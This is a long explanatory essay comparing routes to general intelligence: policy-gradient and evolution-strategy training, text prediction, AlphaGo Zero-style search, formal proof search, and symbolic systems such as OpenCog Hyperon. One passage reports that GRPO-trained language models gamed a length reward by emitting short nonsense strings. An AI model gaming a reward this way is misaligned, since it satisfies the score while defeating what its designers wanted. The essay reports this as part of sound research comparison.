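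These updates can be very noisy. Suppose the delivery robot starts out undecided between the corridors. Each right turn shifts the gap between its two preferences towards right by 6.6 times the step size. Each left turn shifts it towards left by 8.1 times the step size if the fire door is open, or 4.3 if it is shut. On average, the gap moves towards right by only about 0.18 times the step size per trip, so the robot needs small steps and a great many trips. A common remedy is to subtract a running average of past returns, about 6.4 here, from each new return before updating. A right turn then moves the gap towards right by only 0.2 times the step size, while a left turn moves it 1.7 towards left if the door is open and 2.1 towards right if it is shut. The average movement stays the same, with much less noise. But the running average is arguably a crude prediction of reward, so the remedy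 brings back a little of the reward prediction that the method was meant to avoid.

REINFORCE can also learn from delayed reward, though crudely. In a game with a single reward of 1 for winning, it makes every move in a won game more likely, including the blunders. Blunders occur less often in wins than good moves do, so over enough games the good moves gain more probability. A learned value function can often distinguish good moves from blunders sooner.

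### Evolution strategies

REINFORCE experiments with actions. Evolution strategies, which date from the 1970s, experiment with the parameters themselves. The program makes many copies of the policy, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, lets every copy attempt the task, and records one total score per copy. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly:

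θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

Here N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise added to copy n, and Zₙ is that copy's score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the robot has a single weight, and four copies with noise of +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1 score 8, 6, 4 and 2. The standardised scores are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the average product of score and noise is about 0.78. With α = 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.078.

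This procedure doesn't estimate the value of a situation or assign credit to individual actions, so it is the clearest example of search improving a policy without learning to predict future reward. The doubt has always been whether it can scale. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues matched reinforcement learning on games and control problems, but with populations of 10,000 or more and networks of at most a few million parameters. A 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues found that the difficulty of exploring parameters grows with the square of their number, which made the method look hopeless for networks with billions of parameters.

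In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy with a population of 30 to adjust every parameter of seven language models, which had between half a billion and eight billion parameters each. The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the strategy with PPO and GRPO, the two standard reward-based methods for training language models, and gave every method the same number of training evaluations.

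| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Best PPO or GRPO result (%) | Evolution strategies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed PPO and GRPO on every model, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned those two methods separately for each model and used the same settings throughout for their own. In most cases, their method matched the final accuracy of the other two with less than a fifth of the evaluations.

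In a second test, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers about as long as the shortest correct one, such as "Red" for a question about primary colours. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless a strong enough penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such loopholes usually depend on precise parameter values, so they score badly across the copies of the model that evolution strategies create by adding noise to its parameters.

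These are two narrow tasks, and every model had already learned a great deal before the experiment began. Qiu and colleagues say this earlier learning may be why 30 copies were enough, since previous research suggests that adapting a trained language model requires movement in only a few of its billions of dimensions. The result therefore shows that search without value estimates can improve a very large policy that is already trained, but not that it could build one from random numbers. Qiu and colleagues also speculate that evolution strategies may be a necessary ingredient of superintelligence because these methods need no reward for intermediate steps, but REINFORCE doesn't need one either.

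### Predicting text as a source of policies

A language model's prior learning comes mostly from predicting text. Its developers split a huge collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's parameters to make each token as probable as possible given the tokens before it. The trained model is already a policy, because it takes the text so far as its observation and outputs a probability for each possible action, which is the next token. If the text describes a task and the tokens can include commands to a computer, the same network can act as an agent.

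The first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token of human text, is behaviour cloning on an enormous scale. The update for each token is the REINFORCE update for an action with a return of 1, except that a human writer chose the action. In effect, this stage treats all of its training text as a success. In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and a reward-based method makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

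The second stage would hardly work without the first. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) puts the vocabulary of natural language at about 40,000 tokens. That makes roughly 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token answers, and a network that started with random parameters would almost never produce one that earned a reward. If every return is 0, REINFORCE changes nothing. The smallest model in the Countdown experiment had a milder form of this problem. Its accuracy started at 0.1%, and PPO and GRPO had so few successes to reinforce that it never rose above 0.5%.

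Whether text prediction is a third route to general intelligence, outside the two in the claim, depends on what "improved" means. If any search over parameters counts as improvement, the claim covers text prediction, but it also covers nearly every trained network. If "improved" means "made to earn more reward", text prediction fits neither half of the claim, since the model learns neither to predict reward nor to obtain it. Yet Silver and Sutton concede that most of a language model's breadth comes from text prediction. On this stricter reading, the claim needs a further argument that no agent can become general by imitation alone.

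One reply is that evolution and learning from reward shaped the people who wrote the text, so the model has inherited the results of search done by others. That is true, but it concerns the history of the data. A claim about what an agent must learn or contain is weak if an agent can satisfy it by training on text.

### The case for reward from the start

Han and colleagues supply a version of the missing argument. They think text prediction does lasting damage to a model's ability to reason. A model that trains on "5+3=8; 2+1=3" can reduce its errors by learning that an equals sign tends to follow a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. Most text on the internet records conclusions and leaves out the reasoning, so it encourages such shortcuts. Han and colleagues suspect these shortcuts leave the model in a "local minimum", a state that no small change improves, and that later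 training with reward cannot easily get it out. They want models to learn reasoning from reward first, on artificial tasks with few tokens, and then learn language. They would keep factual knowledge in a separate memory that the model learns to consult.

Han and colleagues first tested six models on two obscure programming languages, Brainfuck and Befunge. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a tape of numbers and change them. A Befunge program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can move across it in any direction. The models received the full rules and some worked examples, then attempted tasks that are trivial in ordinary languages. The average score was about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. In Brainfuck, after ten examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o printed two-letter words correctly 13% of the time and never copied a five-character input or sorted five items correctly. OpenAI's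 o1, which had much more reward-based training in reasoning, scored 65% on printing, 95% on copying and 1% on sorting. In Befunge, no model scored above 2% on programs for factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

The results for o1 are some evidence against the proposal. Its developers trained it on text first and then on reward, the order that Han and colleagues think leaves a model stuck, yet it improved greatly on two of the three Brainfuck tasks. It did not improve on the harder Befunge programs, so the scores don't settle whether the proposal is right.

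The conference version, *Position* (2025), claims in its subtitle that general intelligence "requires" reward-based pretraining. It also reports two controlled experiments. In the first, Han and colleagues trained agents to play Go on a small nine-by-nine board. An agent that learned from reward alone won every game against one that had only imitated expert players. They then gave the imitator reward-based training too, with a penalty for straying from its original play. The reward-only agent won 66% of games against it when the penalty was weak and 92% when it was strong.

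The win rate depends heavily on the penalty, so it does not prove that imitation is harmful. Han and colleagues accept that, without the penalty and with unlimited training, both agents could reach the same best policy. They argue that language models need the penalty because without it they drift into gibberish that still earns reward. The brevity test by Qiu and colleagues is a counterexample, though on only one task, because evolution strategies used no penalty and still found short answers that were not nonsense.

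In the second experiment, a small language model had to pick out which of several vectors was at right angles to a given one. Its accuracy on new questions was 89% before any training on the task and 93% after training with reward. When the model first learned to imitate answers without any working and then trained with reward, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on new ones, and it stopped working through the problem step by step. This is good evidence against imitating such answers just before reward-based training. The experiment doesn't test the larger proposal, because every version of the model had started with text prediction, and the version with no further training was already nearly as good as the best.

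Han and colleagues did not train a language model from scratch with reward, which they say is currently infeasible. They also acknowledge that artificial tasks may not transfer to language, and that knowledge and reasoning may be impossible to separate. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup rather than a metal one may be reasoning about heat or just remembering what people do.

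### Later models in unfamiliar languages

For a while, newer models did no better on tests of this kind. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 short problems to solve in Brainfuck, Befunge-98 and three other obscure languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but no model scored above about 11% in the obscure languages, even when it could see the errors and try again up to five times. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved two of the 80 in Brainfuck from the documentation alone.

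Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported very different results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave models a workspace for editing files and running code without limit, and three attempts at each problem's hidden tests. Across four of the languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Weaker models scored much lower, down to 11.3% for Kimi K2.5.

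The two strongest agents often avoided writing the difficult languages by hand. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus wrote a 1,884-byte program that failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. Nobody had suggested this method. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this method, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

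A supporter of Han and colleagues could reasonably object that the agents succeeded by falling back on a language they knew, though turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. GPT-5.4 also solved 29 problems by writing the code directly, far more than two, so the chance to experiment helped it even without Python. The tasks differ from those Han and colleagues used, and Sharma and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had seen these languages in training. Even so, low scores in obscure languages are no longer good evidence that starting with text traps a model, because language models that started that way now get high scores.

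Another of their tests bears on the plan to separate reasoning from knowledge. Written advice describing the successful strategy did not help the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. A small library of working Python helpers raised Sonnet's score to 64, but raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score only from 4 to 7. Sonnet could reason well enough to use the code once it was provided, but Haiku could not.

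### Whether local search is enough

REINFORCE, evolution strategies and text prediction are all forms of *local search*, which improves one set of parameters in small steps without surveying the alternatives. In February 2021, researchers on the AI Alignment Forum argued over whether a process like this could ever produce general intelligence. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) had proposed a learner that keeps many hypotheses about a human demonstrator and asks for help when the leading ones disagree. Evan Hubinger objected that practical training is nothing like this, because local search finds whichever well-behaved model is easiest to reach without evaluating the others.

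Cohen answered that if local search were really so narrow, it would seem unable to produce human-level intelligence. A scientist has to come up with many hypotheses and design experiments to tell them apart. Even someone in a conversation may need to consider two things the other person could mean and ask which is right. Cohen found it hard to imagine an agent doing human-level science if it settled on the first adequate model it found. He himself thought local search could produce human-level intelligence, but less efficiently.

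Hubinger replied that gradient descent cannot do science itself but might find an agent that can. Evolution is the precedent, since it makes no hypotheses but produced people, who do. Because local search is known to be able to produce general intelligence, he wrote, "viability is a question of efficiency". Cohen agreed that a general intelligence need not start from a generally intelligent component, but said that anyone who wanted to build one would need a process much more efficient than evolution. Hubinger pointed out that gradient descent had already learned to classify images, model language and play complex video games on existing budgets, and said he wouldn't bet against it.

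Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, doubted that the contrast was so sharp. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate weighing many hypotheses, and suggested training several networks from different random starting points to recover some of that variety. Hubinger thought that networks from the same training process would tend to make the same mistakes.

Cohen then suggested that a network trained directly as a policy could consider several models of the world internally before it acted. He doubted that a network trained to predict value could do this, because its training target is a single estimate of what the next situation is worth. Hubinger considered the difference minor, and the fire door example suggests he was right. The value of turning left is one number, 6.2, but a network may well have to represent both the possibility that the door is open and the possibility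 that it is shut to predict that number correctly in an unfamiliar building.

Hubinger's distinction has held up well. The agents that Sharma and colleagues tested write a program, run it, see how it fails and revise their idea of how the language works, which is a small version of the experimenting that Cohen thought local search would struggle to produce. Evolution is a less clear precedent for learning a policy directly, because it may have produced general intelligence by building animals that learn to predict reward. In that case, its search found the component that a directly learned policy is supposed to do without. It is also hard to compare the efficiency of gradient descent with that of evolution, because only gradient descent had the written record of human thought to start from.

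## The case for joining a learned policy to look-ahead search

A policy that acts immediately on each observation cannot check its choices for mistakes first. Look-ahead search can, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps. The delivery robot, which chose among three actions each minute, had 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences over ten minutes. If a learned policy rules out the least promising action at every step, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 remain. If a learned value function can also evaluate the robot's position after five minutes, the search can stop there, and only 2⁵ = 32 remain. These reductions matter far more in Go, which has roughly 250 moves to choose from at each turn and about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

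Many researchers therefore want both. The policy proposes a few good actions, search checks them, and training then adjusts the policy to propose the actions that search rated highest. The next search starts from better proposals, so it can find even better actions.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop

The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned from human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters and the rules of Go. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a single neural network takes in the position and produces both a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The program repeats this loop:

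1. In each position, it runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated, gets a value for that position, and adds it to the running average of every move on the path.
2. It chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards each move's share of the simulations, and its values towards the actual results.
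5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

Within a simulation, the program always takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √ΣN / (1 + N)

N is the number of simulations that have taken this move, Q is their average value, and P is the probability the policy gave the move. ΣN is the total of N over all moves available in that position. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations over three moves, so √ΣN is 10.

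| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 79 | 0.20 | 0.5 × 10 / 80 ≈ 0.06 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 10 / 20 = 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.2 × 10 / 3 ≈ 0.67 | 0.37 |

The search tries C next, even though C has the worst average, because two simulations are weak evidence. If the new simulation returns −0.6, C's average falls to −0.4 and its total to about 0.10, so the search goes back to A. If it returns +0.6, the average rises to 0 and the total to about 0.50, so the search tries C again.

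Now suppose C turns out to be strong, and after 1,600 simulations A has 300 visits, B has 100 and C has 1,200. The training targets are then 19%, 6% and 75%. The policy had given C only 20%, so training raises its probability. With z for the result of the game, v for the predicted value and π for these targets, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log P

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The second term is what behaviour cloning uses, except that the demonstrator is the program's own search. Unlike REINFORCE, this method gives the policy a separate recommendation for each position, whoever won the game.

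According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search produces a better recommendation only when the value estimates are accurate enough. At the start of training, these estimates are close to noise, and the reliable information comes from finished games, whose scores follow from the rules.

After three days of training with this loop, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted expert moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) independently introduced the same loop and called it Expert Iteration.

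### MuZero's learned model

AlphaGo Zero's search used the rules of Go to work out the position after each move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced these uses of the rules with a neural network. Their program, MuZero, first turns its observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward from a hidden state and a possible action. It also computes a policy and a value from any hidden state. The search works much as it did in AlphaGo Zero, but on hidden states instead of board positions.

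To train its model, MuZero runs it through five actions from a game it has played. It then compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted policies with the search's recommendations, and the predicted values with the actual outcomes. This training doesn't require the hidden state to describe the board. A robot with such a model could ignore the colour of the carpet, but it would have to represent a fire door, because the door affects the return.

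MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. Zhu lists three uses for what an agent has learned about the world: planning, improving a policy through simulated experience, and acting directly. MuZero fits this list well, since its model supports the search, the search trains the policy, and the policy can also play alone. MuZero still had to practice in the real game, which supplied the score and the list of legal moves at each real turn.

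### Removing the search

The simplest way to find out what search contributes is to switch it off in a trained program. Silver and colleagues did this for Go. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) report the same comparison for chess, using AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. They rate the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

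| Program | What remained after removing search | Rating with search | Rating without | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | Policy | 5,185 | 3,055 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Policy | 2,470 | 1,777 | 693 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Value function | 2,470 | 1,992 | 478 |
| Leela (chess) | Policy | 2,858 | 2,292 | 566 |
| Leela (chess) | Value function | 2,858 | 2,418 | 440 |

The Go and chess ratings are on separate scales, and the programs searched for different lengths of time, so the drops in rating are comparable only within chess. The value function alone beats the policy alone, but it has the small advantage of looking ahead one move, because a program using it has to apply the rules to each legal move and evaluate the result.

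Removing search weakens play considerably, but the networks are still strong without it. AlphaGo Zero's policy alone came within 100 Elo points of the search-based AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. However, that policy had learned from search, so the comparison measures what search adds during play but not during training.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how search affects MuZero's learning in one Atari game, Ms. Pac-Man. They replaced MuZero's training targets with those of Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action, and removed the search. The new agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. In another test, MuZero learned to play well with only six simulations per move during training, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, and it improved faster with more simulations.

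Search during play helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. In Atari, its policy did well by itself, and extra simulations helped slightly, up to about 100. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model is less accurate in Atari. Small errors add up over a long look-ahead, so a model that is right 95% of the time at each step gets ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time.

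### Removing the learned values

Search requires a way to evaluate the positions where it stops, but the evaluation doesn't have to be learned. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs used random playouts. They played random moves for both sides from a position to the end of the game, many times over, and took the proportion of wins as the position's value. These programs reached amateur level but then stalled below professional strength. AlphaGo combined playouts with a learned value function. AlphaGo Zero dropped the playouts, but it also differed from AlphaGo in several other ways, so its gain in strength doesn't show how much better learned values are than playouts.

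Classical chess engines combined deep look-ahead with a hand-written evaluation, a formula that awards points for things like extra pieces and a safe king. Deep Blue used this method to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so superhuman chess requires neither learned reward prediction nor a learned policy. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) recounts that AlphaZero later won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, then the leading engine of this type. But the two programs also differed in search method and hardware, which makes it hard to measure how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from learning. Stockfish's developers have since switched to a neural network for evaluation, which they trained on the judgements of an earlier version that relied on human rules of thumb.

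Deep Blue is a counterexample to the necessity claim only for chess. Its formula was useless for any other game, and nobody wrote one that worked nearly as well for Go. This is roughly what we would expect from premise 4 of the original argument, which is that people cannot write such knowledge by hand across a wide range of tasks.

### Chess without look-ahead

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network of 270 million parameters with no search of its own, which went further than switching off an existing program's search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion examples and took about 8,864 days of computing. The network learned to predict these estimates, and it plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

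In fast games against people, the network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Almost none of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain this result. But its rating against other programs was only 2,299, which is 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a stronger network from the Leela team that also plays without search. It can recognise a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break, and find the only move that saves the draw.

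Ruoss and colleagues removed look-ahead from play, but they trained the network on examples produced by Stockfish's look-ahead, and they consider it unlikely to do much better than Stockfish. The network also had occasional help from Stockfish during play. It chose each move afresh, whereas a program that looks ahead can follow one plan to the end. In completely winning positions, where many moves had nearly the same score, it sometimes switched between ways of winning without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the program therefore used Stockfish to confirm this and then played Stockfish's choice.

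The result also doesn't count against reward prediction, because the network predicts the chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks to copy Stockfish's best move. These solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for networks of the same size that predicted values. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the amount of training data, since each position supplied about 30 values but only one best move.

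All these experiments took place in games, which have exact rules and indisputable results. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it knowledge of the game, including the legal moves in every position and a scoring method that works even when players stop early. A delivery robot has no perfect simulator of the office, and it can't practise on the same scale. AlphaGo Zero's longest training run used 29 million games. If a delivery takes ten minutes, one robot would need about 550 years to complete that many deliveries.

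### Search for proofs

Mathematics offers some of the same advantages as a game if the proofs are in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. The position is the list of statements still to prove, a move is a proof step, and the program wins when the list is empty. AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. Google DeepMind published the method in November 2025.

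Chen and Jiang (2026) explain in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that AlphaProof's search differs from a search in Go because a proof step can split one statement into several. A proof by induction, for example, requires proving a starting case and proving that each case implies the next. The program needs only one successful step from each position, but it must prove every statement that the step produces. It works on the hardest statement first, because proving the others is no use if that one fails. AlphaProof can also continue its reinforcement learning during the test by training on variations of the problem it is trying to solve.

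The company Harmonic used a similar search in its prover, Aristotle (Harmonic Team, 2025). One large language model supplies both the policy and the value function, and Harmonic trains it on the proofs that the search finds. The model also reasons in ordinary language before each step. Aristotle solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025.

A later experiment casts doubt on the importance of the tree search. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) built an agent that attempted 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine. A language model wrote incomplete proofs, and AlphaProof tried to fill the gaps. Other language models ranked the incomplete proofs, and a selection rule related to AlphaGo Zero's used the rankings to choose which to develop next. Tsoukalas and colleagues then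 gave the same nine problems to a much simpler agent, in which a language model wrote a proof, received Lean's error messages, and tried again. The simpler agent solved all nine, while AlphaProof's tree search by itself solved none.

The full agent was still two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, though it was about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. The comparison covers only problems the full agent had already solved, so it can't show which agent would do better on new ones. It also doesn't show that tree search is a bad method. The simple agent failed on every problem when Tsoukalas and colleagues gave it smaller language models, which suggests that its success depended on the strength of the policy. A policy that produces good enough ideas may need little organised search to correct it.

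Results in software verification are similar. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tried to improve on simple agents, which can get stuck on their first approach, by letting a language model choose among several partial proofs. But a simple agent using GPT-5.4 already proved 95% of the 423 specifications in the main test, which left little room for improvement.

Even the simple agents search in a broad sense, since they try something, see it fail and try something else. They can do this because a failed proof wastes only computing time. For the same reason, the distinction between looking ahead and acting matters little in Lean, where the agent can test a step as easily as it can predict the result. The robot, however, loses time if it tries the left corridor and finds the fire door shut.

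### Whether written reasoning counts as search

Some programs build an explicit search tree around a language model. In Tree of Thoughts, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model proposes several next steps and rates each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A standard search algorithm follows the promising branches and abandons the rest. One test is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. Starting with 9 + 13 = 22 cannot reach 24. Starting with 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, and then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. The method has a policy, an evaluation and a search, as AlphaGo Zero does, but unlike AlphaGo Zero it does not train the model on what the search finds.

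Reasoning models write a long passage, sometimes thousands of tokens, before they answer, and researchers can teach them to search within this passage instead of using an external tree. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reviews several methods, including Stream of Search, which trains a model on written records of searches, and ASTRO, which turns the output of a tree search into reasoning that includes mistakes and recoveries. These models learn to carry out a search themselves, whereas AlphaGo Zero's policy learns only which move the search preferred.

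Whether a model's written reasoning is look-ahead search depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, it isn't, because the model produces every token directly from its policy. If the action is the chess move or answer at the end, the text before it can contain look-ahead search, but only if it follows at least two options into the future and the comparison affects the choice. A long calculation that goes straight to its answer doesn't qualify.

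By this standard, some reasoning text qualifies, but the search may be weak. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that language models considered while playing four-in-a-row. The models did not look as far ahead as people do. Models that considered more alternatives played better, but once the analysis accounted for this, looking further ahead explained none of the remaining differences in performance. This correlation from one game leaves open whether models would benefit from deeper search if they did it well.

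The text may also be an incomplete record, because a model can weigh alternatives without writing them down. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that reasons entirely in its internal numbers. On multiple-choice questions, it usually spread its probability over several answers before favouring one, and in 32% of cases it then switched to another answer, usually a better one. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong answers with implausible ones, the phase before it favoured an answer became 54% shorter. However, the model was searching only among answers and did not have to predict what would happen after it chose one.

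## The case for symbols, logic and knowledge graphs

A symbolic system stores its knowledge as statements that people can read and draws conclusions by stated rules, so a programmer can trace a wrong conclusion to the statement that caused it. The programmer can then correct that statement with one edit, which changes every later conclusion that depends on it. A neural network that compares options using internal numbers leaves no readable list of the facts behind its answer. Unlike the robot that kept a tally of past returns, a symbolic system can also combine a new fact with old ones immediately, without trial and error.

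In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, made the much bolder claim that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This is their *physical symbol system hypothesis*. Such a system is a machine that arranges symbols into expressions and runs processes that create, copy and change those expressions. The symbols can stand for things in the world, as "room 12" stands for a room. Newell and Simon added that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating and modifying expressions until one is a solution.

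Whether general intelligence requires symbols depends on what counts as a symbol, just as the rival claim depends on what counts as search. If the bits in a computer's memory count, every neural network running on a digital computer is a symbol system, and the hypothesis rules out almost nothing. If symbols must stand for things like rooms and parcels, the breadth of today's language models is evidence against the requirement, because nobody gave them explicit statements about rooms or parcels to reason with. A small example shows why people believe the separate claim that symbols are sufficient.

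### A graph, a rule and a planner

Suppose the delivery robot's knowledge graph contains six facts:

- parcel 7, has recipient, Ana
- Ana, works in, room 12
- post room, connects to, corridor
- corridor, connects to, room 12
- robot, is in, post room
- parcel 7, is in, post room

The robot also has one inference rule. If a parcel has recipient X, and X works in room R, then the parcel's destination is R. The program matches the first condition to the first fact, which sets X to Ana. It then looks up where Ana works, sets R to room 12, and adds "parcel 7, has destination, room 12" to the graph. The robot's owner has told it to bring every parcel to its destination, so its goal is now "parcel 7, is in, room 12".

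For each action, the planner needs a description of the facts that must hold beforehand (the *preconditions*) and the facts that the action adds or removes (the *effects*).

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a parcel | The robot and the parcel are in the same place | The robot holds the parcel, which is no longer in that place |
| Move to a place | The robot's present place connects to it | The robot is in the new place and no longer in the old one |
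| Put down a parcel | The robot holds the parcel | The parcel is in the robot's present place, and the robot no longer holds it |

The robot can start by picking up the parcel or by moving to the corridor without it. The planner applies each action to a copy of the facts, compares the result with the goal, and continues from there, skipping any situation it has already examined. Connections work in both directions. Within three steps the planner finds six new situations, none of which satisfies the goal. At the fourth step it finds one that does:

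1. Pick up parcel 7.
2. Move to the corridor.
3. Move to room 12.
4. Put down parcel 7.

The planner uses look-ahead search, but it doesn't predict reward or use a trained policy. The robot has a policy in the broad sense that the same facts and goal always lead to the same first action. But it computes that action from the facts each time, and no parameter search has improved the computation.

If Ana moves to room 15, somebody changes the fact about where she works and records that the corridor connects to that room. The robot will then deliver her next parcel there at the first attempt. If somebody wants parcel 7 left in the corridor while the robot waits in room 12, the planner can combine the same three actions into a new plan. If the robot goes to the wrong room, the program can print the facts and the rule that sent it there.

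### OpenCog Hyperon

A graph of simple links cannot directly record "Ben believes that Ana works in room 12", because Ben's belief is about a whole link. OpenCog Hyperon, a software framework for building general intelligence, uses a graph called the Atomspace, in which a link can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, explain that an ordinary graph database could encode the same structures with extra nodes, but its methods for searching and retrieving data would not suit those structures.

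Hyperon programs are written in a language called MeTTa and are themselves part of the Atomspace. MeTTa works mainly by matching patterns that contain blanks. In one of its designers' examples, anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog, every frog is green, and Fritz croaks and eats flies. If a user asks whether Fritz is green, MeTTa follows these definitions and returns "true". If the user asks what is green, it uses the same definitions to find Fritz. MeTTa has no facts about Sam, so if the user asks whether Sam is green, it returns the unresolved condition that Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "false". Because programs and facts have the same form, a MeTTa program can also inspect and rewrite itself and other programs.

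Several processes would work on this shared graph. One is a system of uncertain reasoning called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Suppose 80% of Ana's parcels are heavy, and 90% of heavy parcels but only 10% of light ones need a trolley. A standard PLN deduction estimates the proportion of Ana's parcels that need a trolley as

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

This assumes that Ana's heavy parcels need trolleys as often as other people's do, and likewise for her light ones.

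Another process, evolutionary program learning, creates many small programs, scores them against a criterion, and varies and combines the best. A third process spreads importance scores through the graph so that the other processes focus on the facts that matter to the current goal. Neural networks connect to the graph through an interface that lets MeTTa query them as if they were stores of facts. For a robot arm, MeTTa would write the plan and neural networks would produce the movements. The networks would receive the whole plan at once, so the arm could grasp a cup in a way that suits what it will do with the cup next.

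Goertzel and his co-authors expect general intelligence to come from the cooperation of these processes, which they call *cognitive synergy*. For example, when logical inference gets stuck, program learning can find new patterns in the data about the concepts involved. This is a reasonable way to combine methods with different weaknesses, but the system they described in 2023 was mostly a design, and they acknowledged that Hyperon lacked many aspects of intelligence found in one-year-old children. SingularityNET, an organisation that Goertzel founded, has since built agents that combine Hyperon's memory and logic with a language model.

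### NARS and Soar

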